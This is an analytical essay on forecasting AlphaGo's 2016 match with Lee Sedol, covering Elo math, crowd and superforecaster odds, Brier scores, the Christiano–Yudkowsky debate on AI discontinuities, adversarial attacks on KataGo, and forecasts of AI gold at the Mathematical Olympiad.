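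For a forecast made in February 2016, a standard deviation of 200 points was probably too small. The ten games against Fan Hui already left an error of about 125 points, and estimates of AlphaGo's improvement since then ranged from 80 points to more than 1,000. With a standard deviation of 400, AlphaGo has a 19% chance of winning even at the October gap.

The match formula should come before the averaging, because if the forecaster has underestimated AlphaGo, the same error affects all five games. At −380, this order gives a 7% chance of winning the match. Averaging the single-game chances first gives 14%, and putting that figure into the match formula gives only 2.4%. That calculation treats each game as a separate draw from the distribution.

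For a five-game match, the whole procedure comes close to one formula:

P(match) ≈ Φ(central gap / √(150^2 + SD^2))

Here SD is the standard deviation of the gap, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. You can also invert the formula to find the rating gap that would justify someone's stated odds.

### Odds before the first game

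The largest recorded forecast was Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), which opened on 2 February and attracted 571 forecasters, more than three times the site's average. On 8 March, the day before the first game, its forecasters gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning. Forecasters on Metaculus, another public forecasting site, gave it 64%, and Hassabis gave it about 50%.

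With a standard deviation of 200, a 65% chance corresponds to a lead of about 95 points over Lee. The crowd's forecast therefore implied that AlphaGo would gain about 475 points after October, which was much closer to the 595 points DeepMind later reported than the gain implied by Laskos's growth rate.

Gamblers were less optimistic about AlphaGo. In mid-February, GeekWire reported that the odds on BitBet, a bitcoin betting site, favoured Lee but had been shifting. By early March they were roughly even. These odds are a poor guide to opinion, because some Go players doubted that BitBet would pay the winners.

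Go players mostly backed Lee. Hassabis said in February that most of them gave AlphaGo less than a 5% chance. In the Life in 19x19 thread where seigenblues had questioned whether AlphaGo would keep improving, 71% of 113 voters picked Lee and 20% picked AlphaGo. AlphaGo may have had less support before the match, since Uberdude counted only 17 votes for it after the first game, and that number had risen to 23 in the final tally.

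Lee predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1, according to CTV News. If AlphaGo had still been at its October rating, he would have won by one of those scores 92% of the time. So his forecast was a good one for the program he had studied.

One participant on Good Judgment Open entered the published ratings, 3,140 for AlphaGo and 3,515 for Lee, into an online Elo calculator, which gave AlphaGo a 10% chance of winning. The participant "generously" added five percentage points for AlphaGo's improvement, then raised the forecast to 25% because the crowd's forecast was 55%.

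The participant mistook the calculator's chance of winning one game for the chance of winning the match. On those ratings, the match chance was only about 1%. The participant also allowed for too little improvement. Going from 10% to 15% a game takes about 75 rating points, an eighth of what AlphaGo gained according to DeepMind's later figures. Moving towards the crowd's forecast improved the participant's forecast more than anything else they did.

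The lowest recorded forecasts came from two superforecasters. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a large geopolitical forecasting tournament partly by putting its most accurate participants into elite teams (*Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014).

The first superforecaster started at 10% and lowered the forecast to 5%. The main argument was that Fan Hui would be very lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet had won two in ten against AlphaGo. By the Elo formula, one win in ten puts Fan 382 points behind Lee, and AlphaGo's 80% score puts it 241 points ahead of Fan. AlphaGo would then be only 141 points behind Lee, with a 31% chance of winning each game and a 17% chance of winning the match. But the superforecaster meant one in ten as an upper limit. Fan's published rating implied about one win in 35, which again gives AlphaGo about a 1% chance of winning the match.

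The same person gave Lee a 65–75% chance of winning 5–0. If AlphaGo's strength were known, that would give AlphaGo a 6–8% chance in each game and well under 1% for the match. Most of the 5% match estimate was therefore an allowance for being wrong about AlphaGo's strength, and that allowance was too small. The superforecaster called this one of their five most confident forecasts out of about 50, but advised another participant on Good Judgment Open not to copy it because the superforecaster's own recent scores had been "awful".

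The second superforecaster gave AlphaGo an 8% chance in early February. Another participant asked whether they would bet on Lee at odds of 3 to 2, winning $2 if Lee won and losing $3 if AlphaGo did. On average, that bet is profitable if AlphaGo's chance is below 40%, and at 8% it would earn $1.60. The superforecaster called it a "no-brainer" but declined, explaining on Good Judgment Open that part of the 8% was "playing the game". The site ranks forecasters against each other, so they may gain by submitting forecasts further from the crowd's than their real estimates.

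### Did superforecasters say 20%?

In 2021, people used these forecasts as evidence in an argument about whether progress in AI surprises good forecasters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, and said that he had not disagreed at the time. Another participant looked up the crowd forecasts, which were 65% and 64%, and called the 20% claim false.

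Yudkowsky replied that both sites were open to everyone, and that he remembered the superforecasters being at around 20%. The surviving comments partly support him, since the two superforecasters above were below that. But two is a very small sample, and nobody in the discussion produced an average for superforecasters alone. On Metaculus, 20% was a fairly popular answer, but more than 80% of forecasters gave a higher one.

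Someone also suggested that Yudkowsky might be remembering a different question. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December 2015, about a month before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. It asked about beating any professional, which is much easier than beating Lee. The forecast was around 30% before the announcement and 90% after it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) uses this jump to measure how much the Fan Hui result surprised people, and explains that the forecast stopped short of 100% because people debated whether the match was official enough to count. A simpler reason may be that AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015 and the question was about 2016, so a program still had to beat a professional that year. The 30% is a poor measure of what people expected from the long-run trend alone, since Hassabis had already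 hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened.

The jump supports a narrower version of Yudkowsky's argument. Forecasters had not expected a program to reach professional strength so soon. Once they knew about the Fan Hui match, the crowd thought AlphaGo would probably beat Lee as well.

### Scoring the forecasts

AlphaGo won, so each forecast's Brier score is (1 − f)^2, where f is the probability it gave AlphaGo.

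| Forecast | Probability for AlphaGo | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment crowd, 8 March | 65% | 0.12 |
| Metaculus crowd, before the match | 64% | 0.13 |
| Hassabis | About 50% | 0.25 |
| Participant with the Elo calculator | 25% | 0.56 |
| Second superforecaster | 8% | 0.85 |
| First superforecaster | 5% | 0.90 |

For comparison, AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* calculates the average score of someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time. On the scale used here, that score is 0.16, roughly what a mid-ranked participant in the project's tournament scored. Someone who is always 93% confident and right 93% of the time averages 0.07, close to the scores of the best superforecasters. The tournament's own figures are twice as high because they add the errors for "yes" and "no".

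The crowd's 0.12 is better than these figures, but it is the score for a single question on which the crowd favored the outcome that occurred. Someone who always says 65% and is right 65% of the time averages 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Scores on individual questions vary so much that it would take about 160 independent questions to tell these two forecasters apart reliably.

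A forecast's score also depends on when it was made. Good Judgment Open's page gives a final crowd forecast of 98%, which would score 0.0004, but the question closed on 12 March, when AlphaGo already led 2–0. Metaculus avoids this problem by averaging its score over a question's lifetime, on a scale where forecasting 50% throughout earns zero. On the question about any professional, the community finished at 90% but scored −4.4, according to Metaculus, because its weeks at around 30% cancelled out its later gains.

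A likelihood ratio compares two forecasts by dividing one's probability for the actual outcome by the other's. The crowd gave 65% and the first superforecaster gave 5%, so the ratio is 13 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally trustworthy on this question should now favour the crowd by 13 to 1. The crowd's ratio is 1.3 to 1 against Hassabis's 50% and about 1 to 1 against Metaculus.

Even a ratio of 13 to 1 is modest evidence against a forecaster with a long record. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 50 events a 5% chance, two or three should still happen. If Lee had won the match, the ratio would have favoured the superforecaster by only 2.7 to 1.

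The match is even weaker as a test of methods, because with a single win to score, any method that put AlphaGo well ahead of Lee does well, however badly it estimated the lead. Extending the forum's rank estimates in Elo gives AlphaGo a 99% chance and an almost perfect Brier score, although that projection overshot DeepMind's later rating by about 400 points. Laskos's growth rate gives 13% and a score of 0.75. A forecaster who didn't know which projection was better and weighted them equally would have given AlphaGo a 56% chance, close to the crowd's forecast in February.

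### The score and the 4,500 rating

The score of the match contains more information than who won. If AlphaGo's chance of winning each game is p, its chance of a 4–1 win is 5p^4(1 − p), which depends strongly on its rating lead.

| AlphaGo's rating | Lead over Lee | Chance of winning exactly 4–1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,140 | −380 | 0.05% |
| 3,520 | 0 | 16% |
| 3,739 | +219 | 41% |
| 4,000 | +480 | 23% |
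| 4,500 | +980 | 1.7% |

The first row is strong evidence that AlphaGo was no longer at its October rating, or that the October rating had been too low. The last row counts against the 4,500 rating that DeepMind published from self-play, since the actual score would be nine times as likely if AlphaGo and Lee were evenly matched. The 3,739 rating makes the score more likely still, but that rating already reflects the match result.

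Between these extremes, five games are too few to estimate a rating lead precisely. A 95% confidence interval for AlphaGo's lead, based on the score alone, runs from about −160 to +920 points. Longer matches narrow the range. In *How strong is Alphago (blitz mode) ?*, a thread about the later version that won 60 fast online games in a row, Vargo calculated that a player needs about a 99% chance of winning each game to have an even chance of going 60–0. A 95% interval calculated the same way from those 60 wins puts that version at least 480 points ahead of its average opponent.

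Some people had expected a lopsided score. On Life in 19x19, a member called CutFirstThinkLater argued that top professionals are close in strength because they are all near a human limit, and that a program, which has no such limit, was unlikely to stop at Lee's level. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, added that DeepMind had picked the date in advance and was unlikely to have made just enough progress by then for an even match. A 3–2 score for either side would have surprised him most.

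This argument depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. If the two players are known to be equally strong, the match ends 3–2 one way or the other 62% of the time. If the forecaster's estimate of the rating gap is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 200 points, the probability falls to 42%, and with a standard deviation of 500 it is a little over 20%. So a forecaster could reasonably say both that the match was a toss-up and that it would probably not be close.

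After AlphaGo won the first two games, 73 forecasters answered Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* and put the chance at 25%. Lee won the fourth game. If AlphaGo's chance was the same in every game, the forecast implies that it had about a 91% chance of winning each one, which corresponds to a rating lead of 400 points. Someone who considered every value of AlphaGo's single-game chance equally likely before the match, and then learned only that it led 2–0, would have given Lee a 50% chance of winning at least one of the remaining games.

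The 25% forecast was not unreasonable, and one game can't show that it was wrong. But Yudkowsky had thought Lee "far outclassed" after the second game, and he said that AlphaGo's loss surprised him and many others. He concluded that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs".

### What a rating leaves out

AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of game four. Then Lee played move 78, which Google said had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being played, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79. According to WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016), Hassabis explained that AlphaGo's value network still estimated about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that the estimate dropped sharply only at move 87.

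The design of the search makes such a failure plausible. AlphaGo's search initially favored moves to which its policy network assigned a high probability, so it could spend little time on a strong move that the network rated very unlikely. In a talk that June, Aja Huang of DeepMind offered two possible causes, according to notes in the thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, started by wineandgolover (2016). The right answer may have been too deep in the search tree, or the value network may have been trained on too few similar positions. Huang said the latest version answered move 78 correctly.

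In a rating calculation, AlphaGo's loss in game four counts as one unlucky game. But if Lee had found a weakness he could exploit again, AlphaGo's chance of winning game five should have fallen far more than a single loss would suggest. One professional commentator thought Lee could now read AlphaGo better. Another saw AlphaGo make a similar-looking mistake at move 48 of game five, but AlphaGo recovered and won.

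Researchers later found weaknesses that opponents could exploit repeatedly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program solely to beat it. This program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Its training took about 14% as much compute as KataGo's.

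The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above the level of the best humans, the attacker won 97% of games. The attacker still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

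By the Elo formula, a 97% win rate puts the attacker about 600 points above KataGo, and so far above every human, yet the attacker loses to amateurs. No set of ratings can predict all of these results, because KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

People can use the attack too. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. The co-author even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones.

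KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues retrained it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested KataGo after much more of this training, along with two defences of their own. One defence alternated nine rounds of training between KataGo and an attacker. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition.

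| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, some training on rings | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | A new trick with sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
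| May 2024, trained on both attacks | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences reliably stopped attacks KataGo had already faced, but none of them stopped newly trained attackers. The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so the original type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself may never learn to handle positions the copy would not create.

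These attacks don't mean Lee had a good chance of finding a similar one in Seoul. The attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked and play it many thousands of times, while Lee had five games. Lee also had little to prepare with, since the published games against Fan Hui came from a much weaker version. The first superforecaster had counted this in AlphaGo's favour.

A forecaster can allow for a hidden weakness by adding it to the calculation:

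P(win) = (1 − h) × P(match) + h × P(match if the opponent finds a weakness)

Here h is the chance that the opponent finds a weakness in time and can use it repeatedly. If h is 5% and an opponent who does this always wins, AlphaGo's chance of winning can't exceed 95%, however large its rating lead. For Lee in March 2016, h was probably small, and uncertainty about the rating gap mattered more. But h would be much larger for an opponent who could practise against the same program for months.

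## Judging whether AlphaGo broke the trend

A Brier score depends on who won the match, not on how strong AlphaGo was. To measure how far AlphaGo was ahead of the long-run trend, someone has to establish afterwards what the trend was before AlphaGo, express the lead in years of progress at that earlier pace, and subtract the part that extra resources explain. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried this in 2021 and got answers ranging from five to ten years in a single conversation.

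### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would predict, and measures it by how many years early the progress came:

years ahead = (new level − previous level) / (earlier gain per year) − years elapsed

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new invention then takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years have passed, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and calls anything bigger large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was so clear that the new point lies well outside any plausible continuation. Whether a jump meets this test is a matter of judgement.

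The result can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time in size if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was hyperbolic, which is faster than exponential. The result also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in the cost-effectiveness of explosives.

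AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found jumps of ten years or more in 20 of them, including large, robust jumps in 12. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat these shares as upper limits. Their completed case studies include chess but not Go.

### The chess record

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that the top rating in the association's records rose in a straight line from 1984 to 2018, with no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The most notable departure was a jump of four years' progress in 2008.

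That jump is a good example of subtracting the effect of added resources. The association moved some programs to a faster computer at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points, which is a reasonable estimate of what the new computer added. At the usual rate of 50 points a year, 120 points is 2.4 years of progress, so hardware explains more than half of the jump.

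Chess is not an entirely fair comparison for AlphaGo. The association uses standard hardware, so its record leaves out purpose-built machines such as Deep Blue. A Go record kept on the same terms would have left out AlphaGo's cluster.

### Christiano's estimate

In September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how suddenly very powerful AI might arrive. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as evidence that AI progress can jump. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and tried to work out its size:

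1. From 1980 to 2015, Go programs gained about one stone a year. Christiano took this rate from Grace's 2013 report.
2. The best programs of 2012 played at about amateur 4 or 5 dan. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to extra computing power during play. Since nearly four years had passed, this was close to the trend.
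3. That version was within one or two stones of the best humans, and DeepMind could make up some of the difference with still more computing power. Beating the best human was therefore "really just not a big discontinuity".
4. This reasoning understates the jump, because AlphaGo was a prototype and still improving quickly. Christiano therefore turned to AlphaGo Zero, which was about eight stones stronger than AlphaGo and seven to ten stones ahead of the trend.
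5. Computing power explained about three of those stones. At one stone a year, the rest put AlphaGo Zero perhaps six years ahead of schedule. Christiano reduced this to five because DeepMind's ratings probably exaggerated the lead.

DeepMind's measurements support the deduction in step 2. The cluster added 250 points to AlphaGo's rating, or 1.1 stones at DeepMind's figure of 230 points per stone.

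Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones. He said Elo was the obvious scale, and that someone who converts to another scale afterwards may have searched for one that makes progress look predictable. He asked what the chess record would look like if people measured it in pawn handicaps. He also doubted that the programs of 2012 had really been 5 dan, since they might have earned that rank under narrow conditions, such as fast games.

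Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and redid the calculation on that basis. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of schedule. At least two of the 11 years came from better hardware during play, and self-play had inflated the ratings. Christiano now thought seven to nine years was more accurate. He later edited the message to give a best guess of about ten, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5".

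The estimate rose mainly because Christiano lowered his assumed rate of progress for earlier programs. A lead of 3,200 points is 13.9 stones at 230 points each. If programs had been gaining one stone a year, AlphaGo Zero was 8.9 years ahead, or 5.9 after a three-year deduction for computing power. Lowering the earlier rate from 230 points a year to 200 adds 2.1 years, and reducing the deduction to two years adds one more, for a total of nine.

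Yudkowsky was right to worry about the scale. In handicap games, the best programs of 2012 were about four stones behind top professionals. In DeepMind's 2015 tournament, Crazy Stone, which was probably little stronger than the 2012 programs, was rated 1,929. That was 1,591 points below Lee Sedol, or 6.9 stones by Christiano's conversion. At one stone a year from 2012, programs would close the four-stone gap in 2016 but the 6.9-stone gap only in about 2019. Christiano acknowledged that he had underestimated how much programs had to improve to reach Lee's level.

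### Did Go improve quickly because it had been neglected?

Christiano attributed the fast progress to "extremely little investment in playing better go" before DeepMind. When few people have worked on a problem, a well-funded team can find many improvements at once. As more people join, they use up the easy improvements, and progress becomes smoother.

A week earlier, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) had discussed how to measure this. Christiano suggested plotting Elo against both research spending and time. To predict AlphaGo Zero, a forecaster would need to know how progress changes when a large team replaces a single programmer. Christiano thought most reasonable formulas for the effect of spending would have been roughly right, but proposed none and admitted not knowing in much detail what had happened in board games.

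Staff numbers alone probably can't explain the lead. AlphaGo's team of 15 to 20 people was roughly ten times as big as a typical predecessor's, which is 3.3 doublings. A nine-year lead at 200 points a year is 1,800 points, so each doubling of the team would have had to add about 540 points. Greater investment is a more plausible explanation if it includes training compute, on which earlier Go projects had spent very little.

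Another difficulty is deciding which field was neglected. AlphaGo depended on both computer Go, which few people worked on, and neural networks, which many people worked on. After almost any jump, someone can define the field narrowly enough to make it look neglected. To avoid this, a forecaster has to decide in advance which fields are crowded.

People could check Christiano's claim against other fields. In the conversation recorded by Christiano and colleagues, he argued that translation, self-driving cars and image recognition had improved through a "long slog", and that big jumps occurred where few people worked. AI Impacts' study of image recognition fits this, finding that AlexNet, despite its fame, was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend in error rate. However, the researchers had only two earlier years of competition results for comparison.

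### Small ingredients and a large jump

Yudkowsky first distinguishes a program's technology from its performance. He argues that AlphaGo contained only a little innovation over earlier AI technology, yet "it broke trends on Go performance". A graph of the technology leading up to AlphaGo would show a series of small steps, but a graph of playing strength would not.

Yudkowsky used this to argue against the assumption that a system with 95% of the technology will have about 95% of the effect. His example was the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago. An hour before it reached a self-sustaining reaction, the reactor could almost sustain one. Development was continuous in that sense, but the almost-finished reactor produced much less power than the finished one.

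This argument works against anyone who infers that performance will improve smoothly because a system's components are familiar. It is weaker against Christiano's estimate, which was based directly on playing strength. A forecaster also cannot use it to predict which new combination of old components will produce a jump.

Evidence that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly during training does not count against a jump either. In *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that nobody claims there were massive jumps in AlphaZero's learning curve. He argues that DeepMind took the earlier design apart and rebuilt it, and the new system learned much faster. Katja Grace of AI Impacts also uses "discontinuity" to mean a large improvement from one system to the next, not a sudden improvement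 in a single system during training.

### Drawing the line afterwards

Yudkowsky also distrusted trends drawn after the event. "Trend lines permit anything," he said, because people can look into the past and find a line that leads to whatever happened. He expected that someone would one day fit a hyperbolic curve to a sudden advance in AI, including data from the last three years, and announce that everything had gone according to trend. The *Great Eastern* is a good example of this danger, since its 400-year lead nearly disappears when someone fits a hyperbolic curve.

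He gave another example from *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec extended the trend in computing power and estimated that $10 million supercomputers would match a human mind in computing power before 2010, and that $1,000 personal computers would do so by 2030. Yudkowsky complained that by 1998 journalists were describing this as a forecast of true AI in 40 years. The trend gave two dates 20 years apart, and people could later choose the one that looked better. Christiano thought the book made it fairly clear that Moravec meant the later date, but agreed that there was no obvious reason to wait for cheap personal computers.

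*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The only sign of its rise from 5 to 15 is a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The two rises look identical on a graph of the logarithm of IQ, but people may not identify that as the right measure until after the second one.

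The objection in the case of Go is that few people in early 2015 predicted that programs would beat professionals that year and the world's best the year after. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was on record arguing beforehand that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend. Christiano offered to search his old LessWrong comments. He could also point out that the graph of Go progress he was using dated from 2014, so nobody had chosen its scale to make AlphaGo look predictable.

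That answers the complaint about stones well, but a forecaster using the graph still had to decide how far programs were behind the best humans, whether the plateau after 2012 would last, and how much a large company might spend. The few people who published dates before AlphaGo disagreed by years, even when they used similar data. The 2014 graph shows that a forecaster could have predicted the match roughly on time, but it doesn't show that this was the only reasonable prediction.

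Yudkowsky used AlphaGo as evidence against people who extrapolate trends, and Christiano's best reply was to ask who had predicted it better. Yudkowsky had not predicted AlphaGo's success either. By his own account, he had accepted what he remembered as the superforecasters' 20% estimate and only became nervous in the final days. Christiano argued that two methods that make the same predictions can't have different track records, and he offered to bet on almost any measurable trend.

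Yudkowsky agreed that in 2015 he could not have said that Go specifically would rise above its trend. He thought he would have needed to bet on a portfolio of trends, expecting some of them to break upwards. He argued that such surprises should be expected because people try many approaches to a problem, and the first to succeed is often one that works faster than anyone expected. This argument applies well to a milestone that any program can meet, since the forecaster has to predict the fastest project rather than the typical one.

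On this view, AlphaGo is one result among many, and people discuss it because it was striking. To learn how often trends break, a forecaster needs a list of trends chosen before anyone knows the results. AI Impacts' 38 trends don't meet that standard, because the researchers looked for trends likely to have jumps, but the list does include trends where they found none.

Yudkowsky did offer one general prediction, that AI would keep taking less time to go from first managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans at it. He thought AI had already made this transition faster in Go than in chess. Christiano answered that the step from strong amateur to best human had taken decades in both games.

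AI took decades to cross the human range in Go only if the time is measured from far below strong amateur level. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, puts the time from beginner to superhuman play at more than 30 years, ending in 2017. But Zen reached amateur 1 dan in 2009, only eight years before AlphaGo beat Ke Jie.

Yudkowsky remembered the news of the win over Fan Hui as the biggest shock. He said the match against Lee added relatively little, and described AlphaGo Zero as a milder shock. But by Christiano's figures, the version that beat Fan Hui was close to the trend, while AlphaGo Zero was years ahead of it. People were probably reacting more to the milestone, which they had not expected so soon, than to the size of the gain in strength.

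### "Will it happen?" and "when?"

Someone who had watched Go programs climb from beginner to strong amateur level over several decades could reasonably have expected them to beat everyone eventually. The trend gave much less evidence about when that would happen, which was harder to forecast. So a person who says afterwards that only the timing of AlphaGo's win surprised them still got the harder part of the forecast wrong.

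In mid-2015, Go programs were about 3.5 stones behind. They would catch up in 3.5 years at one stone a year, in almost nine years at the 2011–2015 rate of 0.4, and in 35 years at 0.1. The programs would eventually catch up at all three rates, but the slowest would take ten times as long as the fastest.

A rising trend does not guarantee that a milestone will be reached, because the trend may stop first. Chess programs keep getting stronger, but that does not mean anyone will ever solve chess. The world's population has grown for centuries and may still never reach 100 billion. Using the trend in Go to predict that a program would beat the best humans meant assuming that it was possible to play better than they did and that developers would not run out of improvements first.

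Anyone who made those assumptions in 2015 deserves some credit for being right, especially compared with people who thought Go required uniquely human creativity. But a forecast that AI would "eventually" win fits a win in 2016 or in 2050. It would not have helped someone decide whether to prepare for a win in 2016, and AlphaGo's victory that year does little to support it over a forecast that gave a date and missed by three years.

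Christiano estimates that AlphaGo Zero arrived ten years ahead of schedule, meaning that the trend, extended from 2012, would not have reached AlphaGo Zero's strength until about 2027. This estimate is about timing, so someone can accept it and still believe that programs of that strength were inevitable.

### Choices that change the verdict

AI Impacts' formula can show how much the answer depends on the auditor's choices. The calculation below starts with the version of AlphaGo that played in Seoul. DeepMind later rated it at 3,739, which is 1,810 points above Crazy Stone. Suppose that programs had already reached Crazy Stone's level in March 2012 and that the earlier trend was 200 points a year, as Christiano assumed:

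1,810 / 200 − 4 = 5.1 years ahead

Each of the other rows changes one or two of these choices. Only the single-machine row makes any allowance for resources.

| Choice | Points gained | Earlier points a year | Years elapsed | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul version, starting from 2012 | 1,810 | 200 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| October 2015 version | 1,211 | 200 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| October 2015 version on a single machine | 961 | 200 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
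| AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017 | 3,256 | 200 | 5.6 | 10.7 |
| Seoul version, with DeepMind's 2016 rating of 4,500 | 2,571 | 200 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| Seoul version, with one stone a year at 130 points a stone | 1,810 | 130 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| Seoul version, starting from 2015 | 1,810 | 200 | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| Seoul version, starting from 2015 with the 2011–2015 rate | 1,810 | 92 | 1.0 | 18.7 |

The answers run from about one year to nearly 19. Only AlphaGo Zero and the last row pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

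The start year matters because programs barely improved between 2012 and 2015. Starting from 2012 assumes that they were due to catch up after a pause. Starting from 2015 follows AI Impacts' rule of measuring from the latest data point, but then the auditor should probably also include the pause when calculating the earlier rate. Programs gained 0.4 stones a year between 2011 and 2015, which is 92 points a year at 230 points a stone. With that rate, the jump looks more than three times as large as in the first row, although AlphaGo's rating is the same.

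How far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend depends on how many Elo points a handicap stone is worth, which ranges from 115 to 230 in DeepMind's own data. At the lower values, a trend of one stone a year means fewer Elo points a year, so AlphaGo was further ahead of it.

The October version of AlphaGo is the right one for judging how surprising the win over Fan Hui was, and the Seoul version is the right one for judging the match with Lee. Christiano chose AlphaGo Zero because it is a better measure of what the new methods could achieve once DeepMind had developed them. But its lead does not measure the error of a forecast about March 2016.

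The version of AlphaGo that played in Seoul was probably not a robust discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. A line through the handicap results from 2008 to 2012 reached the professionals' level in 2016, so a win that year was one plausible continuation of those results. AlphaGo Zero is a stronger candidate. Even if programs had kept improving at the 2008 to 2012 rate of about 237 points a year, AlphaGo Zero would have been eight years ahead of the trend.

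All these figures compare AlphaGo with other teams' programs. The version that played in Seoul was five years ahead of the long-run trend but two months behind the trend of AlphaGo's own earlier progress. The Go players' estimates of its early strength imply that AlphaGo gained about 200 points a month from February to October 2015. At that rate, it would have taken three months to gain the 595 points it added before the match, but it took five.

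Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the questions of whether progress jumped within DeepMind and how good the team's second-best design was. If DeepMind had tried and discarded many programs of intermediate strength, its internal record of progress would look much smoother than the public one. Version 13 beat Fan Hui, so there were probably about a dozen earlier versions, but outsiders have no ratings for them.

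## Trying the method on later milestones

One match can't show whether extrapolation works in general, and anyone who tests a method on AlphaGo today already knows how the match ended. Later milestones are a fairer test because forecasters recorded their odds in advance. Most of these milestones involve large language models solving problems, so there is no human opponent whose rating a forecaster could use as the target. Someone first has to build a scale and decide which point on it counts as a milestone.

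### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Each summer, school students compete in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which has six problems worth seven points each. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave AI an 8% chance of being good enough to win gold at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

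In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. It worked under the same rules as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

Professional forecasters did worse than either Christiano or Yudkowsky. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 experts and superforecasters. The superforecasters gave the result a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table also includes two prices from Manifold, a site where people bet play money.

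| Forecaster | Date | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | 0.71 |
| Manifold traders | Early 2022 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Manifold traders | May 2025 | 82% | 0.03 |

The 40% comes from one trader, who reported betting the market down from 58% to that price soon after it opened. Few people had traded by then, so it is weak evidence that the crowd knew better. The 82% comes from a later copy of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

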